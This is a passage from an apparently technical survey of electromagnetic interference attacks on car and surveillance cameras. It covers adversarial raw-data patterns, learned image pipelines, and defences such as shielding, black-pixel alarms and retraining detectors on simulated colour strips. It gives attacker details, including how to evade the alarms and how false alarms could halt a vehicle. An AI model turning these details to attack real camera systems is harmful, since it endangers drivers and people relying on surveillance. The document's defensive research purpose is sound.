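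The finding about the tone curve is more relevant to interference. Leaving the curve out would stop it from enlarging errors in dark areas, but would reduce accuracy on undisturbed pictures. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) reports that later work on raw-data detectors has also found this kind of non-linear step important. Buckler and colleagues proposed replacing the curve with an ADC whose levels are closer together in the dark, which would enlarge a voltage error ahead of the ADC in much the same way.

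They also tried a shortcut for demosaicing, which turns each 2×2 block of the mosaic into one colour pixel and drops one of the two green readings. The shortcut increased errors only slightly. In *Dem2TA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found similarly small effects when they put five demosaicing networks in front of a program that outlines objects. The least accurate network had about twice the mean squared error of the most accurate, but the overlap between the outlines and the true shapes stayed between 76.89% and 76.92%. The choice of demosaicing algorithm could matter more when there is an electrical error. In the earlier example of a single offset row, one algorithm produced an orange-yellow line and another a grey one.

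### The same classifier behind four ISPs

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) kept the classifier, ResNet-101, fixed and changed the ISP. They photographed 1,000 pictures displayed on a monitor and added a faint pattern to the raw values in software. An optimisation program adjusted the pattern pixel by pixel until the classifier gave a label the team had picked at random.

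Two of the ISPs were commercial chips whose internal workings were treated as unknown. The team trained a neural network to imitate each chip and used the imitation to calculate the adjustments. The other two ISPs were simple programs. One only demosaiced the image, while the other demosaiced it and then applied a bilateral filter, which smooths noise but keeps strong edges.

The team made two kinds of pattern for each ISP, ordinary and specific. The specific kind was designed to leave the classifier's predictions unchanged when any of the other three ISPs processed the image. Each range below covers those three ISPs.

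| ISP the pattern was made for | Ordinary pattern: success | Wrong label behind other ISPs | Specific pattern: success | Wrong label behind other ISPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and filter | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% |

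The same raw error can therefore mislead a classifier behind one ISP and have no effect behind another. Removing stages did not protect the classifier, which was easiest to mislead when the pipeline only demosaiced the image.

The two simple programs differ by one stage, a noise filter, which removes some fine patterns but not those designed to survive it. Patterns made for demosaicing alone succeeded 98.2% of the time, but caused a wrong label in only 40.4% of cases once the filter was added. Patterns made with the filter in place still worked 94.3% of the time without it.

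Phan and colleagues' patterns vary from pixel to pixel, and nobody has injected patterns that fine into a CMOS camera. Rainbow bands and colour strips are much larger, so their effect probably depends less on the exact ISP, although its colour settings still matter. Phan and colleagues tested only classification, so their study gives no rates for missed or falsely detected objects.

### An ISP trained together with its detector

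More recent work trains the ISP and the detector together. The ISP's settings become adjustable numbers, and training changes them in whatever direction reduces the detector's errors, even if the picture looks worse to a person. *RAW-Adapter* keeps the familiar stages, which makes it easy to follow:

1. Ordinary software demosaics the raw mosaic.
2. A small network calculates a gain, the width of a blur and a mixing value between 0 and 1. The gain sets the brightness, the blur reduces noise, and the mixing value restores some of the lost detail. If a pixel is 140 before the blur and 110 after it, a mixing value of 0.5 gives 125.
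3. A second small network chooses how to estimate the colour of the light for white balance: from the average of each channel, from its brightest values or from something in between. It also calculates the 3×3 colour matrix.
4. A third network replaces each colour with another, as a lookup table does in an ordinary ISP.
5. The detector receives the result. Extra connections also feed it information from the earlier versions of the picture, in case the processing has removed something useful.

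*RAW-Adapter* compares this design with conventional processing on two sets of real raw photographs, one taken in daylight and one in low light. The scores are mAP in per cent. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, and Sparse R-CNN refines a small set of proposed boxes.

| Processing | Daylight, RetinaNet | Low light, RetinaNet | Low light, Sparse R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing only | 89.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 |
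| Camera's own ISP | 89.6 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| Conventional software ISP | 89.4 | 54.4 | 52.2 |
| *RAW-Adapter* | 89.6 | 62.1 | 59.2 |

In daylight the trained ISP did no better than the camera's own. In low light it gained 3.7 points with one detector and 5.3 with the other, though the low-light test had only 430 pictures. Two neural ISPs designed to make night pictures look good scored about 49 with RetinaNet, well below plain demosaicing. *POS-ISP* (2026) also reports that ISPs trained for detection generally beat the camera's own ISP in low light. Such ISPs can also be fast; the one in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* has only about 3,000 parameters and processes a 3840×2160 picture in under 27 milliseconds.

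These gains come from dim scenes, where better brightening and noise reduction can help a lot. There is no reason to expect the same gain against interference. Steps 2 and 3 choose one group of settings for the whole picture, so a bright band could change how the clean part is processed, as it can with automatic exposure. When a row is lost, bilinear demosaicing has already averaged the red and blue readings inside the colour strip into the green channel by the end of step 1, so no later colour matrix can separate them.

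### Sensor noise, failed rows and flare

*RAW-Adapter* also includes a benchmark with 17 kinds of simulated disturbance, most of them in the raw data. Three are relevant to interference: ordinary sensor noise; sensor damage, which adds black lines for failed rows and white dots for faulty pixels; and lens flare, which adds a pattern of light to the raw values.

The next table gives the mAP of RetinaNet trained only on clean pictures. This version of the detector is smaller than the one in the previous table. Dirty-Pixel replaces the ISP with a stack of neural networks, while Reconfig-ISP searches for the best combination of stages.

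| Processing | Clean | Noise | Failed rows and dots | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing only | 87.7 | 82.9 | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| Dirty-Pixel | 88.6 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 47.1 |
| Reconfig-ISP | 88.3 | 80.6 | 78.8 | 41.2 |
| *RAW-Adapter* | 88.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| *RAW-Adapter*, varied training | 88.9 | 87.8 | 85.7 | 47.6 |

All three designs that trained the ISP jointly with the detector lost more points to noise than plain demosaicing did. The last row of the table shows the effect of also adding random changes in brightness, colour, noise and blur to the training pictures. This cut *RAW-Adapter*'s loss to noise from 5.8 points to 1.1. It also reduced the loss from failed rows, although the training pictures contained no black lines.

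This test did not include a conventional ISP. In a separate test, each detector trained on the same kind of disturbance that it later faced, and the choice of processing then made little difference for two of the three:

| Processing | Noise | Failed rows and dots | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing only | 86.2 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| Conventional software ISP | 86.3 | 85.6 | 76.4 |
| *RAW-Adapter* | 86.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 |

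Flare was the exception, where the conventional ISP scored 7.6 points lower than plain demosaicing. The cause is unclear because the benchmark did not test the ISP's stages separately.

Like lost rows, the black lines remove part of the scene. But the remaining rows stay in place and keep their correct colours, so the benchmark leaves out the effect that Kang and colleagues found most harmful. The 6 to 10 points lost in the benchmark may therefore be much smaller than the losses from real colour strips. Flare is closer to an injected offset because it also adds to the raw values before the ISP. However, it can be bright enough to wipe out parts of the scene, whereas the rainbow bands left the street visible. The benefit of training on disturbed pictures is the result most likely to apply to interference, since it appeared with every kind of processing in the table.

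### Learned processing and unfamiliar pictures

An ISP that learned its settings from ordinary photographs may handle unusual data badly. *UniISP* (2026) trained one on night pictures from a Sony camera and tested it on pictures from a Nikon. It scored 32.1 mAP, below the raw-data baseline's 34.2. The same design trained on Nikon pictures scored 38.4. Even pictures from a single camera can need different processing. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) chose three pipelines that each suited a different group of low-light photographs, and swapping them between the groups made detection worse.

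In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested robot control in simulation. They kept the scene and the simulated raw data fixed and changed the exposure, noise, colour, tone or number of bits, one at a time. Exposure mattered most and the number of bits least. The robots failed when the picture was very dark or very bright. The exposure result is indirectly relevant to interference, because bright bands can cause errors in automatic exposure. However, the robots coped with small changes, and nobody has measured how far a real band shifts the exposure.

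Liu and colleagues then trained several ISPs while keeping the robots' control networks fixed. Across five light levels and three networks, the robots completed an average of 43.0% of tasks with an ordinary fixed ISP, 20.6% with *RAW-Adapter*, and 68.8% with the team's own ISP, which also uses information from earlier frames. *RAW-Adapter* may have done worse here than in the detection tests because the control network could not adapt to its output.

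Conventional processing also did well in Chen and colleagues' detection test, which used raw data simulated from ordinary photographs. RetinaNet reached an average precision of 26.4 with a demosaicing network alone. Adding fixed white balance, a colour matrix and a tone curve raised this to 31.3, higher than *RAW-Adapter*'s 26.8. The team's own design, which also trains the demosaicing network for detection, reached 32.7. The fixed stages may have had an advantage because they turned the simulated raw data back into something like the original photographs.

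In a related test on outlining objects, a smaller version of their design raised the overlap with the true shapes from 77.1% to 80.5%, but its demosaicing got worse, with the quality of the finished picture falling from 34.2 to 31.0 decibels. A demosaicing network trained this way might respond to interference quite differently from an ordinary one, but the team tested no injected errors.

### Detectors that take raw data

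Many "raw" detectors still use demosaiced pictures, so giving a detector raw data may not avoid false colour altogether. For *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) collected 7,785 photographs in both raw and finished form. They demosaiced the raw versions and applied a simple tone curve before detection. Their best detector scored 34.0 on the finished pictures and 33.7 on the raw ones, but the raw score rose to 34.8 when early training also used raw-style pictures. In rain, the gain over finished pictures was larger, from 32.9 to 36.1. These results cover weather and light, not electrical errors.

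Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) skip full demosaicing in *Dark-ISP*. They pack each 2×2 block of the mosaic into one pixel with four values, which halves the picture's width and height. A matrix then applies white balance, averages the two greens and corrects the colours, and a tone curve is applied to the result. They train the matrix and the curve together with the detector, and the matrix can vary from pixel to pixel. They designed and tested the method for low light.

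Applying the earlier examples to this kind of packing, with a simple average of the two greens and no white balance, shows which errors it avoids:

| Error in the raw mosaic | Bilinear demosaicing | Packing into 2×2 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| +40 at one red site | Nine pixels wrong by 10 to 40 | One pixel wrong by 40 |
| +10 on even rows, −10 on odd rows | Reddish tint | The same reddish tint |
| One lost row above a green surface (80, 160, 60) | Purple, about (160, 70, 160) | Purple, (160, 70, 160) |

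Packing stops a single wrong reading from spreading, but it doesn't prevent the coloured tint or the purple strip, because it also assigns colours by position.

A lost row leaves a pattern in the four packed values that demosaicing would blur. On the undisturbed green surface, the two green values are both 160. After a lost row, the green positions hold 60 and 80, which are the blue and red readings, while the red and blue positions both hold 160. A network that receives all four values could learn to recognise this pattern and reassign the colours, if its training included lost rows. *Dark-ISP*'s adjustable matrix could in principle do the same, but Guo and colleagues did not test it on lost rows. Even with the right colours, the picture would still have missing and misplaced rows.

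## Detecting and repairing corrupted frames

Defences against injected errors range from metal shielding around the camera to extra training for the detector. Most deal with only one kind of error, and researchers have tested few of them on a working camera.

### Shielding and compatibility tests

A metal shield weakens radio waves before they reach the circuits. Jiang and colleagues call shielding the cable between sensor and processor the first and most effective step against lost rows, but they found the shielding in existing products weaker than they expected.

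A shield weakens the injected signal but doesn't block it completely. If it cuts the power reaching the cable to a hundredth, an attacker can compensate by transmitting with 100 times the power or, under the standard radio formula, from a tenth of the distance. Zhang (2022), in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems*, says that shields and filters provide finite protection and are not always feasible.

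A camera is also hard to shield because it has to let light in. Köhler and colleagues note that a fine metal mesh in front of the sensor would lower picture quality and give only limited protection. Shielding also traps heat, which makes a CCD noisier. A shield around the data cable leaves the power cable exposed, the route *CamPI* uses.

Manufacturers test products for electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), which includes checking that they keep working amid ordinary interference. But an attacker can search for the frequency that disturbs a camera most and put an antenna a few centimetres away. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2026 study of optically black pixels that earlier attacks succeeded against devices that met EMC rules.

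Sending data as the difference between two voltages does not make a link immune either. Zhang used finely tuned signals to inject complete messages into CAN, a network that works this way and is common in cars.

### Handling errors on the link

The Raspberry Pi's receiver already detects the damage that leads to colour strips. When it discards a row, it sets a bit in a status register, and software could use that bit to mark the frame as unreliable. Counting the rows before the ISP processes the frame would also work. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, a normal raw file with 480 rows contained 384,000 bytes, or 800 per row. A disturbed file contained 380,928 bytes, the equivalent of nearly four fewer rows.

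A better receiver would leave a gap where the damaged row belonged, so a strip hundreds of rows high would shrink to a few missing rows. This might remove most of the harm, since false colour caused about 74% of the accuracy loss in the classification test by Kang and colleagues. The receiver would have to count the missed rows even if interference had destroyed the start of a packet. It could do this using row numbers or the time between packets.

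Jiang and colleagues reported the problem to the MIPI Alliance and the camera makers, and they advise manufacturers to follow the Alliance's error-handling recommendations. They expect proper error handling to prevent the attack but did not test a corrected receiver.

### Optically black pixels as an alarm

If a reading is already false when the transmitter computes the checksum, it passes every check on the link. Such readings are hard to detect because a bright one could come from a headlight or from interference. Zhang and colleagues therefore detect interference using optically black pixels, which a headlight can't affect because no light reaches them.

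Without interference, a black pixel's reading K consists only of noise, n. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. The designer chooses a small probability ε of a false alarm from one reading, and the threshold θ follows:

N(θ) = 1 − ε

The alarm goes off if K is greater than θ. The paper prints the condition for θ as N(θ) = ε, but a small ε would then put θ below almost all normal readings, so nearly every clean frame would set off the alarm.

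Interference that raises the reading by δ gives K = n + δ. It escapes detection if n + δ ≤ θ, which means that the noise must be no higher than θ − δ. The probability of this is N(θ − δ). If the interference affects r rows and the noise in each row is independent, the probability that all of them escape is

N(θ − δ)^r

On the OV5647 sensor, clean black pixels averaged about 16 with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and the threshold for single readings was 21.69. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and each row has one black pixel. If interference adds 3 to each reading, a row goes undetected if its reading without interference would have been at most 18.69, or 1.79 standard deviations above the average. The probability of this is 96.35% for one row, but 0.9635^100, or about 2.4%, for all of 100 rows.

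| Interference adds | 1 row escapes | 10 rows escape | 100 rows escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 96.35% | 69% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.02% | Practically 0 |

The first line shows that checking more rows also causes more false alarms. With 16 black pixels in each of the sensor's 1,944 rows, this model predicts about two readings above the threshold per clean frame, which would set off the alarm in about 90% of clean frames. The measured rate was 2.5%, so the real noise must produce far fewer high readings than the bell curve predicts. A designer should therefore set the threshold from measurements of clean frames.

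### Tests on four sensors

Zhang and colleagues also tried several statistics that summarise all the black pixels in a frame. The standard deviation worked best overall, averaging 1.5 in clean frames and 40.4 in disturbed ones. It rises whether interference pushes readings up or down. The team used the standard deviation to compare four sensors and reported two measures.

- The area under the curve (AUC) refers to a graph of the share of disturbed frames detected against the share of clean frames flagged, over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a random disturbed frame has a higher score than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.
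- The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the alarm misses the same share of disturbed frames as it wrongly flags of clean ones. Lower is better.

| Sensor | Columns of black pixels | Threshold | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 3.026 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 16 | 4.596 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 4 | 5.829 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4 | 4.729 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

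For the OV5647, this means 27 false alarms in 1,000 clean frames and 27 misses in 1,000 disturbed ones. At 30 frames a second, the camera would produce about 49 false alarms a minute, so a system should not react to a single flagged frame. The team chose each threshold to produce the equal error rate on the frames it had collected, so the alarm may do worse on a new camera. The thresholds in the table show that each camera model needs its own setting.

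The alarm also responded to weak interference. At transmitter powers below 2 watts, the colour strips were barely noticeable, but the black pixels still differed clearly from normal. With the antenna 20 centimetres away, no strips were visible and the black pixels did not change significantly. Changing the sensor's temperature from 14 to 50 °C had little effect on the clean readings.

The calculation takes 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, about 0.4% of the time between frames at 30 frames a second. Checking fewer pixels would be faster but cause more mistakes. In the test of single readings on the OV5647, using one column instead of 16 raised the EER from 0.025 to 0.108. Using all 16 columns but only three or four rows raised it to 0.188.

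Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network to recognise disturbed strips of black pixels. It made no errors in their test but needed 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per frame, too slow for 30 frames a second. The perfect score may overstate the network's accuracy. The 9,000 strips came from only 90 pictures, and the paper describes dividing the strips, not the pictures, into training and test sets. The network may therefore have been tested on strips from the same pictures it was trained on.

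### What the black-pixel tests leave open

The black pixels in these tests were ordinary pixels that the team had covered with opaque material, because most commercial sensors do not give users access to the real ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the two kinds have the same circuits. But real black pixels usually lie at the sensor's edge, and the sensor may process their readings before users can access them. The alarm could use real black pixels only if the manufacturer built it into the ISP or released their readings. The team reports that a leading sensor manufacturer confirmed this was feasible.

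Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker has almost no chance of evading the alarm for a full second, or 30 frames. If the alarm misses 2.7% of disturbed frames, the probability of 30 misses in a row is 0.027^30, or about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁸. This assumes that misses are independent, but a steady signal just too weak to reach the threshold could escape in every frame. If the alarm misses the same 2.7% of signals every time and catches the rest, the probability of 30 misses in a row is 2.7%. False alarms can also come in runs, for example while a harmless transmitter is near the camera.

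The tests also left out very short pulses. The shortest signal tested lasted 6.7 milliseconds, long enough for the OV5647 to read about 200 rows, while *GlitchHiker*'s usual pulses affect only about three. If the receiver discards those rows, it also discards their black pixels. Zhang and colleagues expect a pulse to disturb the black pixels in the next row too, because that row is already gathering light. The link's own error report would cover the case where rows are discarded.

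### Taking a nearly black picture as a test

To detect interference without black pixels, Köhler and colleagues proposed having the camera take single frames at random moments with the shortest possible exposure. Almost no light reaches the photodiodes, so any strong signal in that frame probably comes from interference. Zhang's thesis uses a similar idea for simpler sensors, such as microphones, by switching their power in a secret pattern.

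If each frame has a 1 in 30 chance of being a test, an attacker who can't tell which frames are tests and disturbs 100 frames has a (29/30)^100, or 3.4%, chance of avoiding every test. The camera loses about one frame a second to testing. Köhler and colleagues warn that bright sunlight could still expose the test frame and that ordinary sensor noise could set off the alarm. They did not test the method. It would probably be poor at detecting lost rows, because a black picture has almost no colour for the ISP to render incorrectly.

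They also considered a dummy sensor, a copy of the real one that cannot respond to light. It would output only the interference, which the camera could subtract from the picture. But adding the dummy would roughly double the sensor's size and cost, and the two sensors might not respond to the same frequencies.

### Comparing colours and filling in missing rows

Other methods work on the picture. The colour-difference check by Jiang and colleagues converts two pictures into a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, then measures the distance between them. In six scenes, this distance stayed fairly steady for normal pictures and rose or fell sharply under attack. Jiang and colleagues give no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate for the check, so its accuracy is unknown.

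A check that looks for changes in colour needs a reference picture known to be clean, because comparing each frame with the one before would miss a corrupted strip that stays in the same place. In a moving car, a passing lorry would also change the colours, so the check is better suited to a fixed surveillance camera with a mostly unchanging view.

Kang and colleagues tried replacing each missing pixel with the median, or middle value, of its 3×3 neighbourhood. This recovered part of the classifier's lost accuracy when a moderate number of rows were missing, but helped less as more rows were lost.

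A missing pixel has at most three usable neighbours above it and three below, because the rest of its row is missing too. If 16 of a picture's roughly 152 rows are missing at random, about 81% of the missing rows have an intact row on both sides. If 76 are missing, only about 25% do, and a similar share have no intact row on either side, which leaves no real readings for the median.

In a raw mosaic, the adjacent rows also contain the wrong colours. A blue surface might give raw readings of R = 60, G = 60 and B = 180. If a blue-and-green row is missing, the six readings around a missing blue pixel are all red or green, so their median is 60 instead of 180. A repair before demosaicing should use the blue readings two rows above and below.

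Most of a colour strip could be repaired without this kind of guesswork. Inserting an empty row where the loss occurred would restore the colours below it, leaving only the missing row to fill. The software would need the row's position, which it could get from a receiver that recorded its errors. Without that record, it might find the position by comparing the frame with the previous one, if the scene had barely moved.

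### Training the detector on colour strips

A detector can also be trained to tolerate strips that remain. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a 2024 pilot study of adversarial training, which means training on deliberately disturbed examples. They trained one copy of each detector further on clean pictures and another on pictures with simulated strips, using 700 pictures for training and 300 for testing. They scored each copy by mAP@0.5.

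| Detector | Clean pictures, original detector | Strips, original detector | Strips, trained further on clean pictures | Strips, trained on strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| YOLOX | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Training on strips recovered about 42% of the lost score for DETR, 27% for YOLOX and 19% for Faster R-CNN. More than half of Faster R-CNN's improvement also appeared after extra training on clean pictures, so learning about strips explains less than half of it. The other two detectors got worse after training on clean pictures, perhaps because they overfit the small set.

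The paper reports that training recovers up to 91% of performance. This figure comes from YOLOX at an IoU threshold of 0.75, where training raised the score on pictures with strips from 0.37 to 0.43, compared with 0.47 on clean pictures. The detector therefore went from 79% to 91% of its clean score, which means the training recovered 60% of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues did not report how well the retrained detectors worked on clean pictures. A car's camera will rarely, if ever, be under attack, so even a small loss of accuracy in normal driving could outweigh the benefit of retraining. They also used only simulated strips in this test.

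### Which defences work against rainbow bands and CCD patterns

Rainbow bands and CCD patterns remove no rows, so link checks cannot detect them and median repair has no gaps to fill. Training on colour strips might help a detector handle other false colours, but the pilot study did not test this.

The black-pixel alarm would probably detect rainbow bands if the signal also reaches the black pixels, because the bands vary from row to row and so increase the standard deviation. If interference adds an offset a to half the rows and subtracts it from the others, the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to √(1.5² + a²). This crosses the OV5647's threshold of 3.026 when a is about 2.6, on a scale that runs to 1,023. An equal offset in every row would leave the standard deviation unchanged, so the alarm should also check the average.

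CCD patterns are harder to detect this way. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may not work directly on CCD cameras, where interference can target individual pixels. An attacker who knows the timing of each row, as Ren and colleagues did, could pause the signal while the camera reads the black pixels. Pausing the signal would not work on a CMOS sensor that samples a whole row at once. The random short exposures suit CCD cameras better, because the attacker does not know which frame to avoid.

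### After an alarm

The system first has to decide whether the alarm is real. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several frames. If false alarms occur independently in 2.7% of frames, a majority vote over groups of five frames will give a false alarm about once in 5,300 groups. At six groups a second, that is roughly one false alarm every 15 minutes, compared with 49 a minute without the vote. Each vote takes a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 2.3 metres.

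A surveillance system can then alert a guard and save the raw frames. A car can ignore the corrupted frames and rely briefly on the objects it was already tracking. If the alarm continues, the car has to switch to other sensors, slow down or stop. An attacker can therefore stop the car just by setting off the alarm.

A second camera helps most if it uses a different sensor model, which is less likely to respond to the same frequency. Köhler and colleagues point out that an attacker could still target both. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is not a fully independent check either. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that electromagnetic signals can disturb a lidar's receiver, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even in devices that have undergone strict EMC testing.
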